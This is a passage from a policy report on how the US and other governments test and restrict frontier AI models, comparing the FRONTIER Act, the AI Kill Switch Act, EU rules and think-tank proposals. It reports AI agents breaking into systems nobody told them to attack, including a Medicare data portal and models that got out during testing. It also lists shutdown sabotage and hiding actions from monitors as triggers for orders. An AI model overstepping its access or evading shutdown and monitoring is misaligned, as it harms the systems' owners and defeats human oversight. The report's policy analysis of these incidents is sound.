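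In another case, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, Fortune reported. Cantwell and Rounds wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents", though that figure covers many kinds of unexpected behavior, not just break-ins.

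These incidents strengthened the case for letting outsiders examine models. Until then, the main security argument had been that a criminal or a foreign government might misuse a powerful model. Now models had broken into systems that nobody had told them to attack, and the companies running them had failed to prevent it. In the Medicare case, the victim went three months without knowing about the breach. A government that relies on companies to report such incidents may hear about them late.

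But the access scheme in the June order might not have caught any of this. A company may use a model internally for months before the government's 30 days begin. The Hugging Face break-in happened during the company's own evaluation, possibly before the 30 days had started. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to require independent testing before companies deploy models "both internally and externally".

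A related problem is that the threshold measures how well a model can hack, not how likely it is to break into something without being asked. A model of middling ability could do real damage if it ignored its instructions and came across a badly protected portal. Testing for this behavior takes longer, since it may appear only once in thousands of runs. The tests are also risky. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems during testing, so government testers would need to contain a model better than its developer did.

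Reviewing models that stay inside a company would raise different civil-liberties concerns. Officials would need to be involved throughout a model's development, and they would see far more of a company's research than they do in a single month before launch. A company that depended on their approval for its experiments would find it hard to refuse their other requests. The government would not be keeping the model from readers or customers, though, because nobody outside the company would be waiting to use it.

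The administration chose a lighter response. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Unlike a review before release, the pact could in principle cover internal use, because a company's own staff are there when an agent starts to misbehave. As of November, the administration had not said how it would check whether companies kept their promises. The groups that wrote to the Senate had already complained that earlier voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The Medicare case is a good reason to share that doubt, and anyone relying on the pact would at least want it to include a deadline for telling victims.

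### The NSA's request about cryptography

In early December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

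The two companies responded on December 5 with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The NSA has a stronger security argument here than it would for an ordinary software flaw. Maintainers can patch a program in days or weeks, but replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, because banks, phones and government systems all have to change together. Nobody can withdraw a mathematical method once it is public. But the agency also breaks other countries' codes, so it has a reason to want some weaknesses kept secret longer than public safety requires.

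The government would probably also have a weaker free-speech case here than in the dispute over Fable 5. Lutnick restricted a commercial service, while the NSA's reported request concerns research, and judges have been more willing to protect scientific ideas than anything resembling a model's weights. The request has a precedent in the agency's voluntary review of academic papers around 1980, but this time the agency's director also decides which of the companies' models count as covered.

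The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a long pause would mainly delay the people designing replacements, while a rival with a similar model could find the same weaknesses. A short delay to warn the people who run affected systems is easier to defend if someone decides in advance when it will end.

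Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether a pause had happened. Customers noticed within hours when Fable 5 disappeared, but they would not notice if two companies decided not to look for a proof.

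## Proposals for testing with limits on government power

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on testing frontier models, though its members had drafted several bills and policy groups had suggested other proposals. These range from a study of government pressure on AI companies to a full licensing system. Most would let officials stop a dangerous model but require them to give reasons. The European Union already has a similar law.

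### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA) on June 4, two days after President Trump signed his order on early access. They wanted comments before introducing a formal bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office.

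The draft would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its current budget. CAISI would license private auditors called independent verification organizations, and every large developer would have to hire one to check how it manages catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists fines of up to $1 million a day but no power for CAISI to hold back a model. Large developers would also have to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work, which would help the volunteers who did not get access to Mythos Preview.

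Section 141 of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines jawboning as any "official or unofficial effort" by a federal employee to get a person or company to restrict, promote or alter lawful expression, even through an implied expectation. This is much wider than the coercion the Supreme Court condemned in *NRA v. Vullo*, since it would include polite persuasion. The section would require the Commerce Secretary to study jawboning but wouldn't forbid it. He would have to report to Congress within a year, with recommendations on record-keeping and on remedies for people whose speech is harmed. The study would also examine whether anyone can trace a model's moderation decisions to government pressure, which is the problem SpeechMap raised about Fable 5. The Commerce Secretary is an unfortunate choice of investigator, because he restricted Fable 5 himself eight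 days after the draft came out.

The Cato Institute thinks a study is too little, given how much research on jawboning already exists. It wants officials to disclose their communications with AI companies, except for classified or private information. Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act within a week of the draft. Cato's larger objection is that section 141 overlooks export controls, tariffs and emergency declarations. It wants Congress to limit all of these powers. The June shutdown supports this objection, because even a complete record of officials' complaints about chatbot answers would probably have contained nothing about Fable 5.

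### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan, two other Republicans and two other Democrats introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, without the speech study. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, gives the bill's full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

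As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization to report at least every six months on how well they control catastrophic risks. The reports would also cover models that developers use only internally.

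Section 8 contains the power to stop a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict one that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", in these steps:

1. The Secretary reaches a preliminary judgment and gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days at most, and sends Congress a copy within three days.
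3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The department must then decide within 30 days, and it has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary may issue a final order, with written facts and reasons, for up to 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The company may challenge the final order in the federal trial court in Washington.

Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company has met them. This protects well against the gradual escalation that Turner Loesel fears, because officials could not keep adding demands to an existing order. They would also have to publish final orders, with redactions.

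The risk must be catastrophic, meaning that it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would have been hard to fit into that definition. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have argued that rival models already provided the same help. But the Secretary could have argued that rthe rivals' models don't matter, because a separate exception for public information covers only information available from somewhere other than a foundation model.

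Under the bill, no court could block a provisional order before the final order, except on a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. That exception doesn't clearly cover a company that says a particular order punished it for speaking out, as Anthropic said of the Pentagon's measures. A provisional order could have lasted longer than the 18-day shutdown in June. Lutnick would have had to state a basis for the order and describe any fix that would end the danger, which is more than he did, but he wouldn't have needed a judge's approval. A scheme that followed the *Freedman* rules would require court review much sooner.

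Section 8 would also be the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could sue if officials used any other method. This would largely answer Cato's complaint about export controls, but it depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and a later secretary could do the same and argue that section 8 doesn't apply. The clause would also do little about requests like the one OpenAI received before GPT-5.6, because a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue over a request it has already accepted.

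### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day. It would require large companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argued that no law guarantees companies can do this when a system gets out of control.

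Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a shutdown or a milder step only after something had gone wrong. The triggers include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Ignoring an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

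Because a test result alone could never trigger an order, officials couldn't use this bill to keep a model off the market while they bargained over its release. It is therefore the least threatening of the bills to people worried about gatekeeping, but it is useless for giving hospitals advance warning. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it is unclear whether it would cover the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models started inside a test and then got out.

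The appeal process is weak. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the order has no expiry date. An order under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lapses if the Secretary does nothing, which gives officials a reason to act quickly.

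### The bills that came next

In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill goes furthest, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The paper describes it as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Formal licensing would at least give companies a decision they could challenge, but every covered release would have to wait for approval, even if it raised no concerns.

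None of these bills is close to becoming law. In June, the House Science Committee advanced an Obernolte bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire.

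The next Congress will probably be more interested in oversight. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, predicts more oversight after a strong Democratic showing in November and advises AI companies to review their past dealings with government and how they keep documents. Those documents could finally show what officials asked for. New legislation will be harder to pass because Trump remained opposed to regulation as of September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the likelihood of a veto because he thinks it will push Congress toward lighter rules.

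### Proposals from policy groups

The Center for American Progress would make any restriction on a model subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, "regardless of the authority used". That wording would cover an export control as well as a new emergency power, and so avoid the gap described in section 8. The proposal does not specify how long a temporary restriction could last.

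The congressional override would be weaker than it sounds. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to cancel an executive action only by passing a bill, which the president who imposed the restriction could veto. A restriction that expired unless Congress extended it would work better.

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the June order but change who does the testing. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have secure buildings, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers' money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, which would make it easier to notice if officials favored a political ally. But the assessors would depend on the department that blacklisted Anthropic, so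 the plan protects better against industry influence than against a vindictive official. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a new agency built around CAISI. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. For an acute threat it could complete an emergency review in 72 hours and impose a temporary order, followed by a written decision within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, also wants the remedy to match the problem:

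| What the review finds | What the agency could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people misusing the model | Narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability with safeguards that people can get past | Temporary restrictions and controlled access |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order |

This is the most useful idea in his plan. Amazon's bypass seems to belong in the first row, or at most the second, but in June the government went straight to the last. People would still argue over which row a finding belongs in, so the categories would need definitions a company could read in advance.

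Rasser defends a 72-hour review, though developers test their own models for months, because testers would be checking one specific claim about a model they had already studied. That is reasonable if the first review was thorough. He counts only about 30 staff at CAISI, and quotes an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that equipping it properly would cost $84 million a year. With too few testers, a deadline meant to protect companies from indefinite delay also lets dangerous models through unexamined.

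### Britain and the European Union

The UK institute tests a company's models only if the company agrees, so British users have little reason to fear it as a gatekeeper, but it can't make a reluctant company cooperate.

The EU AI Act is a binding law. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, poses such a risk. The company must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

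Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a company follows the rules when its documents don't settle the question. The Commission can demand access through an API or other means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must give reasons for demanding access and set a deadline. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to respond first, normally with at least 10 working days to do so, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

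Companies don't need the Commission's approval before release, so the EU's system is less of a gate than Rasser's. But it gives officials more room on content than any of the American proposals described in detail here. Systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights or "society as a whole", and the act's preamble mentions false or discriminatory content and damage to democratic processes. An EU official could therefore have a lawful reason to examine a model's political answers, though the Commission would have to justify any order that followed.

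### The designs side by side

The entries for the FRONTIER Act describe the July text.

| Design | Who tests | Legal basis | Public standard | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present US arrangement | NSA and CAISI | Executive order, voluntary | No, the threshold is secret | Up to 30 days |
| UK institute | Its own staff | Agreements with companies | No pass mark | None fixed |
| EU AI Act | AI Office or appointed experts | Statute | Duties are public, with no pass mark for hacking | Commission sets one for each request |
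| GAAIA | Licensed private auditors | Draft statute | Rules for auditors and developers | No wait before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Proposed statute | Commerce Department rules | Reports every six months; orders last 45 days, then 90 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No tests before release | Proposed statute | List of incidents | No limit on an order |
| Center for American Progress | Not specified | New statute | Promised but not specified | "Temporary" |
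| Federation of American Scientists | Federally funded research centers | Existing order | For choosing partners only | Up to 30 days |
| Rasser | New agency and outside evaluators | New statute | Set of graduated remedies | 30 days, or 72 hours in an emergency |

| Design | Who can stop a release | Appeal | What the public sees | Is content off limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present US arrangement | Nobody under the order; Commerce has used export controls | None in the order | Very little | No known rule |
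| UK institute | Nobody but the company | Not needed | Some test results | No |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | EU courts | No duty to publish test results | No |
| GAAIA | No agency | Courts | Companies' safety plans and model reports | No, only a study of pressure |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Hearing, then a court | Final orders and redacted reports | No, but orders need a listed danger |
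| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after an incident | Petition, then a court | No duty to publish orders | No, but orders need a listed incident |
| Center for American Progress | The executive branch, temporarily | Courts, perhaps Congress | Required disclosure of restrictions | Not specified |
| Federation of American Scientists | No new power | No change | Criteria for partners | No change |
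| Rasser | New agency | Courts | Unclassified findings | Not specified |

### A disagreement on day 25

Suppose a company gives the NSA a covered model on day 1 and plans to send it to trusted partners on day 31. On day 25, testers get past the model's safeguards, obtain a working attack on hospital software, and ask for another month. The company replies that its filters will catch nearly all such requests and that a rival's public model can produce the same attack.

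Under the present US arrangement, the company may lawfully go ahead on day 31. Officials could ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, or send an export-control letter, as they did with Fable 5. The company would have to guess which to expect, and it would probably agree to wait, based more on that guess than on whether the testers were right.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to claim an imminent catastrophic risk. One attack on hospital software might qualify if it could endanger more than 50 patients. Suppose the Secretary gives the company two days to fix the problem and issues a provisional order on day 27, and the company requests a hearing that day. The department has until day 57 to decide. If it then drops the matter, the order lapses by day 64. If it issues a final order on day 57, the company can then go to court, but the order can run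 until day 147. Either way, the testers could get nearly all of the month they wanted without convincing a judge. The company would know the grounds for the order and what would satisfy the Secretary, so it could more easily fix the model or later show that the order was unjustified.

In the EU, the company could also release on day 31. It might already have told the AI Office about the model, but the office may not know what the American testers found. Once officials learned of the attack, they could ask for documents, demand access and run their own evaluation. If the evaluation confirmed a serious risk, the Commission could order better safeguards or a withdrawal, usually after hearing the company for at least two weeks. Such an order might work for a model on the company's own servers, but it would come too late if the company had published the weights on day 31.

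### Keeping testers away from political answers

No design in the tables expressly puts a model's political answers off limits. Cato comes closest by asking for content-neutral standards that cover only a short list of catastrophic harms. It worries that strict auditors and large fines will otherwise lead companies to refuse lawful requests that merely look risky.

A stronger version would be a content firewall, a rule that limits security testers to security matters. The law could list the dangers they may test for and require them to record every change they request. It could also bar the people who examine unreleased models from scoring political answers, which CAISI did for DeepSeek, or from judging whether models are neutral enough for federal purchase. A company that received an improper request could then cite the specific rule it violated, and an inspector could compare the recorded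 requests with the changes the company made.

A public record of officials' communications with developers matters more than a prohibition on censorship. The FRONTIER Act would let the public see final orders and redacted assessments, but not what officials say in meetings. Using private verifiers would not remove this problem, because the Commerce official who licenses them could also revoke their licenses, giving them reason to pay attention to that official's wishes.

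A firewall would also limit the government's ability to test whether AI models manipulate people, which some researchers consider a serious danger. Such a test, like the UK institute's, has to examine persuasive writing, perhaps about politics. Congress could leave this testing to universities and companies, which cannot hold up a release. That would be a reasonable concession to make the government's tests easier to trust, especially since hacking and weapons tests don't depend on tests for manipulation.

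### The case for creating no new power

Cato would rely as far as possible on existing laws and on courts extending them to new technology. Breaking into a hospital's computers, for example, is a crime whether or not the intruder used AI. Punishing misuse lets everyone else use a model without waiting for permission, and it requires proof of something that happened rather than a forecast. It works least well when the hacker is in a country that won't extradite him, or when an attack has already killed patients.

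Opponents also argue that industry or politicians would capture any approval office and make it serve them. Large companies can more easily afford its procedures, though the FRONTIER Act's exemption for smaller developers would reduce that problem. They can also hire its former staff. To deal with much of the remaining risk, Rasser proposes cooling-off periods, fixed terms for the agency's leaders and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. He argues that the present system is already captured, because one chief executive's private complaint set off the June shutdown. But he goes too far in calling the risk from a permanent agency "strictly less", because a captured agency with a mandatory review could affect every frontier release, whereas the officials who improvised in the summer of 2026 acted against two companies' models.

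But rejecting a new law would leave the old powers in place, and officials have kept finding uses for them. After the June letter, they made the request to OpenAI and then the request to keep models from British testers. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has now set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, much as the FRONTIER Act would require by law. Cato's position is consistent because it would cut back the old powers too. A president facing what looked like an imminent attack would probably find some authority to use anyway, so a short emergency power with early court review, combined with a ban on using other authorities, seems better than leaving the law as it is. Trump would have to sign that ban, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.
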